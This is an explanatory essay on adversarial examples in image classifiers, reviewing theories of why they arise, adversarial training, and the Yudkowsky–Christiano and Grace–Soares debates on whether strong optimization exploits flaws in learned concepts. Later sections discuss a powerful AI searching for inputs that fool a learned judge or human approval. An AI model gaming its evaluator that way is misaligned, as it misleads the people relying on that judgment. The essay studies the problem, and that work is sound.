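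Hein and colleagues noted that their theorem does not strictly apply to real images, which can't be scaled up without limit because pixel values stop at 1, so they ran a test. They had to multiply the pixel values of random noise by a median factor of only 1.5 before a digit classifier reached 99.9% confidence, and by 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

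The same paper proves the opposite for radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design close to a literal prototype model. Each unit stores a point and responds strongly only to nearby inputs, so far from all the stored points the network gives every class about the same probability. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a simple RBF network misclassified 55% of their adversarial digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 61% on ordinary digits. It also gave no confident answers to random noise. But RBF units generalize poorly because they do not recognize an object that has moved or changed much, and the researchers failed to train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data.

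Hein and colleagues also tried to train ordinary networks to be unsure about noise. Training on random noise lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, but a search around the noise images raised it to 98.5%. When they ran such a search during training and trained on the images it found, the same attack raised confidence to only 11%, and accuracy on real photographs did not fall. However, the network was as confident as before on photographs of objects from unfamiliar classes, and a large enough *α* could still produce 99.9% confidence.

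### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Many parts of a network compute weighted sums, and small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in such a sum. If there are *n* pixels and the average size of a weight is *m*, moving every pixel by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by *εmn*. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel out, so their effect grows only with the square root of *n*. The coordinated change is therefore roughly 28 times as effective as a random one for a digit with 784 pixels, and nearly 400 times as effective for a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

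This explains why a purely linear classifier was even easier to attack than a deep one, with an error rate of 99.9%. If different networks all learn something close to the best linear rule for the same task, the same change should mislead them in the same way. When a deep network and a linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, while the RBF network agreed with the deep one in only 54.3% of such cases.

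*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly by computing the boundaries of the regions in which a network is linear. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, though they should share one if the linear explanation is right. The path between them also crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems right for the strict version, in which the network is linear all the way from the image to its adversarial example. But the network's output can change slope many times along the path and still rise steadily, so the result doesn't rule out the weaker idea that many small effects add up.

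### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data, not the network. Photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. They call these patterns *non-robust features*. People don't notice them, but training a classifier only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

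In their best-known experiment, they took a training image, such as one of a dog, altered it slightly until a network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, and it got many of them right. The visible dogs could not have taught it what a cat looks like, so the tiny changes must have contained real information about cats.

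*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this data. In the first, the experimenters chose each new label at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In the second, they gave every image of one class the same new label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network learned the hidden patterns even in the second version.

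If the explanation is right, the network's concept has generalized in a sense, because the network learned a real regularity that holds in new photographs. But the people who chose the labels had a different regularity in mind, and the labels alone were not enough to distinguish the two. The tank detector in Yudkowsky's story failed for the same reason, with the weather as the misleading pattern.

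But the theory doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes a second kind, *adversarial bugs*, which exploit the blind spots of one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the non-robust patterns count as useful features. The hidden patterns may also be partly recognizable to people. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the changes computed from several networks can cancel enough noise to reveal a recognizable shape, such as a frog.

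### Geometry in many dimensions

The third explanation starts from the number of dimensions. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a simple problem where the two classes are the surfaces of two concentric spheres. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly by measuring the distance from the centre, and trained networks make very few errors. Yet points that they misclassify lie close to typical points that they classify correctly.

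This is because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any region of it that isn't extremely small. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 0.1% of the inner sphere, and these errors form a round cap. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a typical point is about 1.37 away from the cap, almost as far as from another random point. In 500 dimensions, the distance is about 0.14. Geometers have proved that no other shape of the same size is farther from a typical point on the sphere, so a classifier could not avoid the problem by arranging its errors differently.

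To explain the adversarial examples, then, we need to explain why the network makes any errors at all. *Adversarial Spheres* points this out, and adds that better generalization would also make the network more resistant to attack. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) supports this with a different learning method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attack, after training on a modest amount of data. The dimension alone therefore does not force a classifier to fail.

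Other results are more pessimistic. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports a proof by Shafahi and colleagues that adversarial examples are inevitable even for perfect classifiers, if the images of each class are spread widely enough through the space of possible images. Real photographs probably don't meet that condition, because they occupy a thin, highly structured part of the space. Zhao raises a similar objection to the sphere results, which he thinks probably don't explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. People also see the same photographs, with the same number of pixels, and changes of this size don't normally fool them.

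Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the thinness of the data. If real photographs form a thin sheet in a space of thousands of dimensions, training determines the classifier's behaviour on the sheet but not in the thousands of directions that lead off it. This is close to the exploited-boundary view, except that the undetermined region begins right beside every example. It can't explain every adversarial example, because other researchers have found some that stay on the sheet.

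### Interference between features that share units

Networks often need to represent more features than they have units. ResNet-18, a common photograph classifier, reads the scores of 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activity and letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call *superposition*. When the network reads off feature *j*, it gets

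*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ),

where *a*ⱼ is the true strength of the feature, the sum runs over all the other features, and *v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ is the overlap between two directions. A natural image contains few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can raise many features together. If the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with 50 others, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as an actual cat might.

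Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Such networks pack more features into the same units when the features appear rarely. They trained 30 networks with different amounts of packing and found that vulnerability to attack rose with packing, except for one dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Training the networks to resist attack also reduced packing, so packing and vulnerability affect each other.

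Their evidence from real image classifiers is less direct, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in one. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks meant to split a classifier's activity into separate features, and found that these worked better on classifiers trained to resist attacks. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a multi-step attack raised the number of active features from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. A single-step attack raised it only to 128, which fits the theory less well.

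*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the right answer is known for every possible input. Each input contains some evidence for each of several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network must compress this evidence into a small number of units. The researchers used the overlaps between the class directions to calculate the most damaging change in advance. A gradient search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

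When the network had as many units as there were classes, it kept the class directions separate, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. Overlap between class directions could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the training data did not constrain how the directions were arranged, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

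The same pattern appeared in vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier. When the model had only two numbers to represent ten classes, the overlaps predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes it did not target, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With ten numbers for ten classes, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Crowding among the final class directions therefore explains little in that case, although earlier layers may be crowded. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

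These results temper the connectionists' optimism. The shared units that let a network apply what it has learned about chimpanzees to gorillas also let an attacker activate one concept through others. Distributed codes need not have this weakness, since a network with enough units can spread patterns over many of them without overlap. The weakness comes from packing in too many features. Gorton and Lewis point out that this packing also lets a network do the work of a much larger one, so removing it might make the network much less capable.

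### How large is a network's idea of a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how much of the whole space of images a network assigns to a concept, whereas the explanations so far mostly concern images close to a photograph. They define the *perceptual manifold* of a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The whole space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions, because each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

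To sample from this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise, follow the gradient that raises the log-probability of the class, and reset any pixel value that leaves the range from 0 to 1. They stop when the probability passes 0.9. Each sample therefore comes from a search much like those that produce fooling images. They collect up to a million samples and estimate the dimension of the set in two ways.

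The *participation ratio* measures how evenly the samples spread over directions. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … are the variances along the principal directions of the samples, the ratio is (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*². It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 3,072 if the variation is equal along all 3,072 directions.

The *two-nearest-neighbour* method estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/*d*), which falls towards 1 as the dimension rises. It is 2 on a line, about 1.035 in 20 dimensions and about 1.001 in 500. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method's results for networks are only lower bounds.

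| Images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Natural photographs of one type of scene, such as bedrooms | about 20 | about 45 |
| Perceptual manifold of CLIP for such a scene | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

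The standard network classified about 95% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but the samples from its manifolds look like noise. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network confidently puts exponentially many images in a class where people would not put them. They call this *exponential misalignment*.

CLIP, in the last row, learned from pictures and their captions rather than a fixed list of classes. It scores how similar any image is to any text. A photograph of a cat scores about 0.3 against "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The researchers set the threshold at 0.6, twice the score of a real photograph, and still found images that reached it but look like noise. As a control, they searched for images that matched a meaningless string of letters. That set had the same dimension as those for bedrooms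 and other scenes, to within statistical error. The size of the sets therefore seems to reflect how CLIP scores images in general and to have little to do with the meaning of the text.

Strictly speaking, every network's perceptual manifold has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any image in it leaves the probability above 0.9. The set of images that people recognize as cats also has 3,072 dimensions in this sense, since a slightly grainy cat is still a cat. The two measures instead describe how widely the samples spread. Because the samples start as noise that already spreads in every direction, a search that needs to move them only a little will return a participation ratio near 3,072, whatever the exact shape of the set. The figure of 3,060 is therefore best read as evidence that almost any noise image lies near an image the network confidently classifies as a cat.

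Natural photographs are also an imperfect stand-in for a human concept. People recognize cats in cartoons, sketches and badly damaged photographs, which together would span more dimensions than photographs alone. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table, but it is unlikely to vanish, because anyone can see that the samples are not cats.

### From dimension to vulnerability

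A simplified model connects the size of a concept to adversarial examples. The perceptual manifold becomes an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, placed at random in a space of *D* dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max(0, √(*d*/6) − *R*)²,

where *R* is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The ellipsoid extends in *d* of the directions, so only the remaining *D* − *d* count in full, which gives the first term. The second term is the distance left over if the ellipsoid isn't wide enough in its own directions. For *D* = 3,072, the first term is about 510 when *d* is 10 and only 2 when *d* is 3,060. With realistic radii, the total falls from about 500 to about 50.

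The model predicts the trend correctly but not the scale. In the standard test on CIFAR-10, an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, which allows a squared distance of about 3. A distance of 50 is far outside that limit. For real networks without protection, the measured squared distance from a random image to their manifolds falls towards zero, much lower than the model predicts.

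Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by how well they withstand attack. Most had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. They predicted that networks with higher *robust accuracy*, the share of test images on which strong attacks fail, would have lower-dimensional manifolds, and that these would lie further from a random image. Both predictions held, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. The squared distance reached about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds, more than the 512 expected between two random images. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

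Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, against about 10 for natural photographs. The directions in which their samples varied matched those of real photographs hardly better than chance. But the ratio differed greatly between classes. One network with a robust accuracy of 71% had ratios of 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and the samples for these classes were recognizable. Another, with a robust accuracy of 43%, had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and all its samples looked like noise. So a network can withstand a fair number of attacks on real photographs even when a search from noise finds nothing recognizable.

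This comparison supports a link between low dimension and robustness but does not show which causes the other. If a network resists small changes, a search that starts from noise has to go further before it succeeds, and the extra distance may itself concentrate the samples in fewer directions. The two predictions are therefore less independent than they look. The comparison also excluded networks whose design hides useful gradients, and the search failed on two combinations of network and class. To test whether low dimension causes robustness, researchers would have to train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds by some other means and check whether they become robust.

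### Do classifiers learn prototypes?

A classifier that is right about 95% of photographs has learned something about cats, and such networks behave sensibly when a search is confined to real images. Besides creating adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues searched held-out photographs for those that most strongly activated a particular unit. The top photographs resembled one another in ways people could see. The same was true for random combinations of units, which suggests that the meaning lies in the pattern as a whole, as expected of a distributed representation. When a search could alter the pixels, the same networks gave nonsensical results.

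Ordinary classifiers reproduce much of Rosch's order from clear cases to poor ones when they are given photographs, but their scores do not peak at the clear cases. CLIP, for example, scored noise at 0.6 and a cat at 0.3. Classifiers seem to have learned something more like a set of cues that separate one class from another. These cues are enough for sorting photographs, because things in natural categories that have the right cues are usually good examples too, but a search can find images that have the cues without being examples of the class.

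An RBF network's confidence peaks at a stored example and falls away from it, but RBF networks are much worse at recognizing new photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a trade-off. A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, so it recognizes unfamiliar members of a class but also accepts a great deal that doesn't belong, while an RBF unit accepts only what is close to its stored point. Generative models are not necessarily more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to represent the whole distribution of digits, and when they used it as a classifier, it misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits. The recognizable deer and horses from the most robust networks suggest that the trade-off is not absolute, since those networks still classify ordinary photographs well.

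## Classifiers trained against attack: whether their categories come to match human ones

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, disagreed about whether engineers could get rid of such failures. In comments on a summary of Christiano's plans for building safe AI, Yudkowsky said he expected gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, to leave "weird squiggles" in what the network learned. He meant inputs that look typical but that the network misjudges, like the adversarial examples found for image classifiers. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them all.

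Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and hence more data, to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to get most of them right. He guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano's guess was about altered versions of natural images, while Yudkowsky's claim covered anything a powerful search can find. A classifier could therefore confirm Christiano's guess and still have squiggles on other inputs. Christiano also didn't need a network to match human categories exactly, since he hoped to keep training a system on the strange inputs it produced and to leave a wide margin around any action that could do irreversible harm.

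### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average loss over the training examples. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which an attacker first makes the loss as high as possible:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ], where ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

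Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its label, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the change *δ*, no larger than *ε*, that most increases the loss. The outer part finds the weights that keep the loss low despite this change. In practice, each round of training generates attacks against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. Each round needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

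Projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack on image classifiers, approximately solves the inner part. When researchers measure the size of a change by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values), the attack can simply shrink an oversized change to the limit. With a limit of 3, for example, it multiplies a change of length 4 by three quarters. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used seven steps of size 0.5 and a limit of 3 to train networks for an experiment on human vision. With seven extra gradient calculations per round, training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

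The attack's steps may miss the worst change, so a low loss in training does not prove that a network is safe. Some networks resist this attack only because their gradients give it no useful direction. Researchers therefore usually measure robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, not all of which rely on gradients. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) left seven networks out of a comparison because AutoAttack could not run on them properly, and they suspect that earlier work had overestimated how robust those networks were.

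Madry and colleagues found that training against multi-step attacks makes networks resistant to attack, and that a network's capacity affects how well this works. A robust classifier has to separate a small ball around each training image from the balls around images of other classes, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone, as an ordinary classifier does.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list the accuracy of four robust classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without AutoAttack. The attack could change each colour value by at most 4/255.

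| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L had the highest robust accuracy, 62.3%, of the 21 classifiers in the study, 19 of which ranked among the top 24 on RobustBench in February 2025. The larger networks did better, as Christiano expected, although their training also differed. But changes that people hardly notice still made Swin-L misclassify more than a fifth of the photographs it had classified correctly.

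The formula also assumes that the label a person gave to the image *x* is correct for every image within *ε* of it. This is safe when *ε* is tiny, but a tiny *ε* leaves most images without any label. An attack limited to 4/255 can move a photograph by a Euclidean distance of at most about 6, whereas two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Adversarial training gives the network no direct guidance about images farther than *ε* from every training image.

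### Searching a robust classifier for its idea of a class

Attacks on a robust classifier look different from attacks on an ordinary one. Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes a classifier of handwritten digits that Madry and colleagues trained to resist attack. Attacks had little success until they could move a digit by a distance of about 4, and at that distance they changed what the digit looked like. They erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Some meaningless specks remained, but a person could see why the classifier had changed its answer.

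Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this property to make pictures. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of the training images and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then adjusted the image along the gradient that raised the class score, keeping it within a fixed distance of the start. This produced varied, recognizable pictures of the class, even though the network had not been trained to generate images. The same method turned rough sketches into realistic animals and filled in missing parts of photographs.

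The pictures also scored well on the Inception Score, which measures image quality using another classifier's confident predictions. On ImageNet they scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. But they scored 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so the classifier that computes the Inception Score can also classify them with high confidence. The pictures are recognizable, but less like photographs than their Inception Score suggests.

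Resistance to small changes does not guarantee that a network has learned the intended category. When the same researchers tried to turn images of horses into zebras, one robust classifier changed the background because it had relied on the background to tell the animals apart. The tank detector in Yudkowsky's story could also pass a robustness test while relying on the sky, since tiny pixel changes can't easily disguise cloudy weather.

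These searches were also fairly mild, because they began from images that already had the average colours and layout of the class and could not move far from them. When Salvatore and colleagues searched from pure noise, even the most robust networks produced recognizable images for only some classes.

### Small changes that people see too

If a robust classifier uses the same features as people, an attack on it should also work on people. Gaziv and colleagues tested this with photographs of nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. They altered the photographs using an ordinary network and three versions of it trained against changes of size up to 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine animals.

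The researchers allowed changes of up to 30, because random changes of that size don't affect what people see. That is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. But it changes a typical colour value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, roughly ten times as much as in the first adversarial examples, so people can see that something about the picture is odd.

Changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were designed with the network trained at a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers at a distance of 30 no longer matched the original animal. When the search aimed for a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Mixing in a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same distance, did not change people's answers. When the method was applied to unrelated pictures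 from the internet, people classified them as the target animal 55% of the time.

Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between categories "wormholes". The match between network and people was imperfect, since people typically needed about twice as large a change as a second network trained the same way. Still, the result is good evidence that adversarial training teaches a network some of the features that people use.

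The result also means that optimization can shift human concepts. A search can change what most people report seeing while staying close to the original photograph, even when guided by only a rough model of human vision. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because a search guided by a better model might need smaller changes.

The participants may not have been making mistakes. An altered picture is no longer a photograph of any real animal, and if it now has the eyes and skin of a frog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer. The participants also had to choose one of nine animals after a brief look. Showing the images for 0.1 or 0.8 seconds made little difference, but people might have answered differently if they had been able to study them. The experiment therefore shows that people's categories lie surprisingly close together, but not that people will confidently mistake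 static for a frog, as ordinary classifiers will.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed attacks on neurons in the visual system of monkeys and found them about as easy to mislead as the units of robustly trained networks. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader inferred that a machine could learn a concept such as "good" that was as robust as his own. But he also concluded that if a superintelligence arranged his surroundings to excite whatever part of his brain detects virtue, they would feel extremely virtuous to him and might not look at all virtuous to anyone else.

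Both conclusions go far beyond what an experiment on vision can show. But the second describes a real difficulty for anyone who wants human approval as the final test of a system's output, because a search can optimize against a human judge just as it can against a network. The reader wondered whether the median response of 100 people would help, since their individual quirks might cancel out.

### Pictures made to divide two robust classifiers

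Gaziv and colleagues let a classifier choose the changes and then asked people whether they agreed. Reznik and colleagues instead used the four classifiers in the table above to make images that two classifiers put in different classes. If people agree on what such an image shows, at least one of the two classifiers must be wrong by human standards.

Earlier researchers had run this kind of search directly on pixels and often got images that people could not recognize. Such images expose a fault, but they are a poor test of where a classifier separates lions from race cars, because its training never covered things that are neither. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the inputs of BigGAN, which had learned to produce images like those in ImageNet. Each input consisted of 128 random numbers, which they kept at roughly their usual overall size, and two numbers that set the mixture of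 the two classes. The resulting images were sometimes odd, but all contained something like an object.

An evolutionary algorithm tried 22 inputs at a time for up to 500 generations, looking for images that raised

log *p*₁(*A*) + log *p*₂(*B*),

where *p*₁(*A*) is the probability that the first classifier gives to class *A*, and *p*₂(*B*) is the probability that the second gives to class *B*. The sum can approach its maximum of zero only if the first classifier is almost certain of *A* and the second is almost certain of *B*.

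The researchers used eight classes, including golden retrievers, lions, race cars and garbage trucks. They ran at least eight searches for every pair of classifiers and every ordered pair of classes, then kept the three most divisive images from each set, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two classes with no time limit. Every image received ten judgments.

| Predictor of a person's choice | How often it was right |
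|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers, on images made to divide it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| One of the four classifiers, on images made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| One of 17 other robust classifiers, on all images | 67.3% on average |
| Another person, on all images | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the images made against a given classifier | 85.0–86.8% |

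On the images made to attack them, the four classifiers predicted people's choices no better than chance. Ambiguous images cannot explain this, because even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched 48.0% to 52.6% of their answers, while the majority answer among other people matched about 93%. A comparison that included the confidence of both classifiers and people found a weak correspondence for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, far below that among people.

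### What the selection of images builds in

The two classifiers always give opposite answers to a two-choice question, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. The four classifiers' scores must therefore average 50%, however good the classifiers are, and the scores do add up to 200%.

A classifier could still have scored well above 50% under this design. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four classifiers' probabilities, with realistic variation between individuals. That classifier agreed with the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, even on images made against it. No classifier came close to this with real people, and the most uneven split between two classifiers was 57.9% to 42.1%. The search therefore found errors in all four, about as easily in one as in another.

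The result is weak evidence of how often these classifiers disagree with people about ordinary pictures. Eight searches could examine up to 88,000 images, of which the researchers kept three, so the searches would find even rare errors. That makes the result a reasonable test of Yudkowsky's claim, which was about what a search can find. The search was fairly weak by the standards he had in mind, since it used no gradients and was limited to images that one generator could produce. Even so, the first eight runs supplied 991 of the 1,008 images.

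The comparison with people is uneven, however, because nobody searched for images on which one particular person would disagree with everyone else. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that such images may exist for each of us. The 17 other classifiers allow a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. Even this gap may be somewhat inflated, because the 17 probably share some errors with the four classifiers that the search exploited, and the search didn't try to exploit errors that people share.

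The first two rows of the table also bear on the idea of using many judges. A classifier predicted people's judgments much better when the search had targeted other classifiers, so some of the errors were peculiar to the classifier under attack. Combining several judges should remove some of these errors, but not the ones the judges share, and a search could also target the combination.

All 21 classifiers learned to resist the same kind of attack, which limits the change to each colour value separately. Gaziv and colleagues had found that networks trained this way were much worse at steering people's judgments than networks trained with a limit on Euclidean distance. The networks used to find the wormholes might therefore have done better in this test.

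### Whether the squiggles are going away

Davis took the wormholes as a tentative sign that Christiano's guess might be right. He reasoned that if attacks on a robust classifier also change what people see, its category boundaries must lie close to human ones. He thought that patterns people overlook and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces probably explained most adversarial examples, and that better and perhaps more expensive training could fix them. But he warned against using a function that is right about nearly all natural inputs to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones.

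Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, answered that adversarial training seemed to treat symptoms, making a network rely less on certain features without fixing whatever led it to prefer them. He also doubted that the method could protect a concept such as "a good situation" from a superintelligence. Engineers must specify in advance which attacks to train against, and a superintelligence might try anything. They also need correct labels for the attacked inputs. They could not reuse the original label for an input that had changed too much, and asking people would be slow. It might also be unsafe, since the wormholes suggest that people have adversarial examples too.

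The later evidence supports Dai's point about labels and suggests that robustness is largely separate from agreement with people. Reznik and colleagues found that classifiers disagreed with people outside the neighbourhoods where adversarial training supplies a label, although people classified most of the images there consistently. Across the 17 other classifiers, neither size nor robust accuracy predicted agreement with people. In an earlier comparison of 118 networks by Hoak and colleagues, a network's average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 7% of the variation in robust accuracy, and its similarity to recordings from the visual system explained at most 13%.

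This doesn't refute Christiano, whose guess was about altered photographs. Robust accuracy on those has risen with larger networks, though it is still far from perfect. Seventeen classifiers are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of size, and the largest had about 200 million parameters. In the discussion of Davis's essay, one commenter pointed to a vision network with 22 billion parameters that relied on shape over texture 87% of the time, close to the human 96%. Smaller networks rely much more on texture. Dai suspected that the network's designers had deliberately aimed for this, and he asked whether larger networks also come to resemble people on unfamiliar inputs. The commenter thought that neither networks nor human vision generalize very well there. He argued that people cope with the unfamiliar by experimenting, reflecting and talking to one another.

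Yudkowsky's prediction holds for the robust classifiers tested so far, because a modest search still finds inputs that they judge differently from people. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images of each class look like, instead of only which label an image should get. In earlier tests on digits and small colour photographs, classifiers that did this predicted human judgments better than those that learned only to tell classes apart. Classifiers built from text-to-image generators have also made errors much like people's. Nobody has yet shown that such classifiers would draw more humanlike boundaries on images as varied as ImageNet's.

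## Generated faces: sampling from a concept versus maximizing it

Generators had already come up in this dispute in 2022, in an argument about whether human values are fragile. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky had claimed that leaving out a single human value could make the future worthless. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not actually doing either, and so give itself the feeling. Yudkowsky thought that leaving out any one of several values would make the future worthless, but that this wasn't true of every value.

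### A face without a nose

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that by the same reasoning human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) But networks trained on photos of faces do not leave out noses. She showed eight faces from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that generates a new face for each visitor, and said she had not picked the best ones. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed engineers could make such failures very rare.

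In her view, a child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom. A network that learns from many examples makes other kinds of errors, which she expected to be small. She also pointed out that people's values differ. If a machine's values fell within that range, the future it shaped might be no worse than one shaped by some other person. She therefore asked how close a machine's values need to be to human values.

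A simple model shows how Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right. Suppose a machine divides its resources among ten goods, such as novelty and friendship, and the result's value is the product of the ten amounts, each raised to the power 0.1. The best division gives every good a tenth. If the machine learns half the correct weight for novelty and spreads the missing weight evenly over the other nine goods, it gives novelty 5%, and the result is only 2% worse than the best. If it learns a weight of zero, it gives novelty nothing, and the result is worthless. The machine optimizes as hard as it can in both cases, so strong optimization does not turn every small error into a disaster.

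### The faciest possible thing

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, was unimpressed by the faces and wrote on Twitter, "Wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." He said that AIs can work out what a face is, but that if someone asked them for the most facelike thing possible, the result would not look very human.

The website's faces came from StyleGAN, in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a face and a discriminator learns to tell generated faces from real photographs. After training, the generator makes each face in a single pass, without any search. Soares was asking instead about the image that scores highest on a face detector, which others in the online discussion expected to be horrifying. Earlier searches for images that score highly on image classifiers give good reason to agree with them.

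One of Grace's defenders answered that nobody needs to run such a search. People who want a picture of a face sample one from a generator, and the results are excellent. He thought Soares was describing older programs such as DeepDream, which altered pictures to strengthen a classifier's response and filled them with strange shapes. Future machines might also plan by sampling plausible plans.

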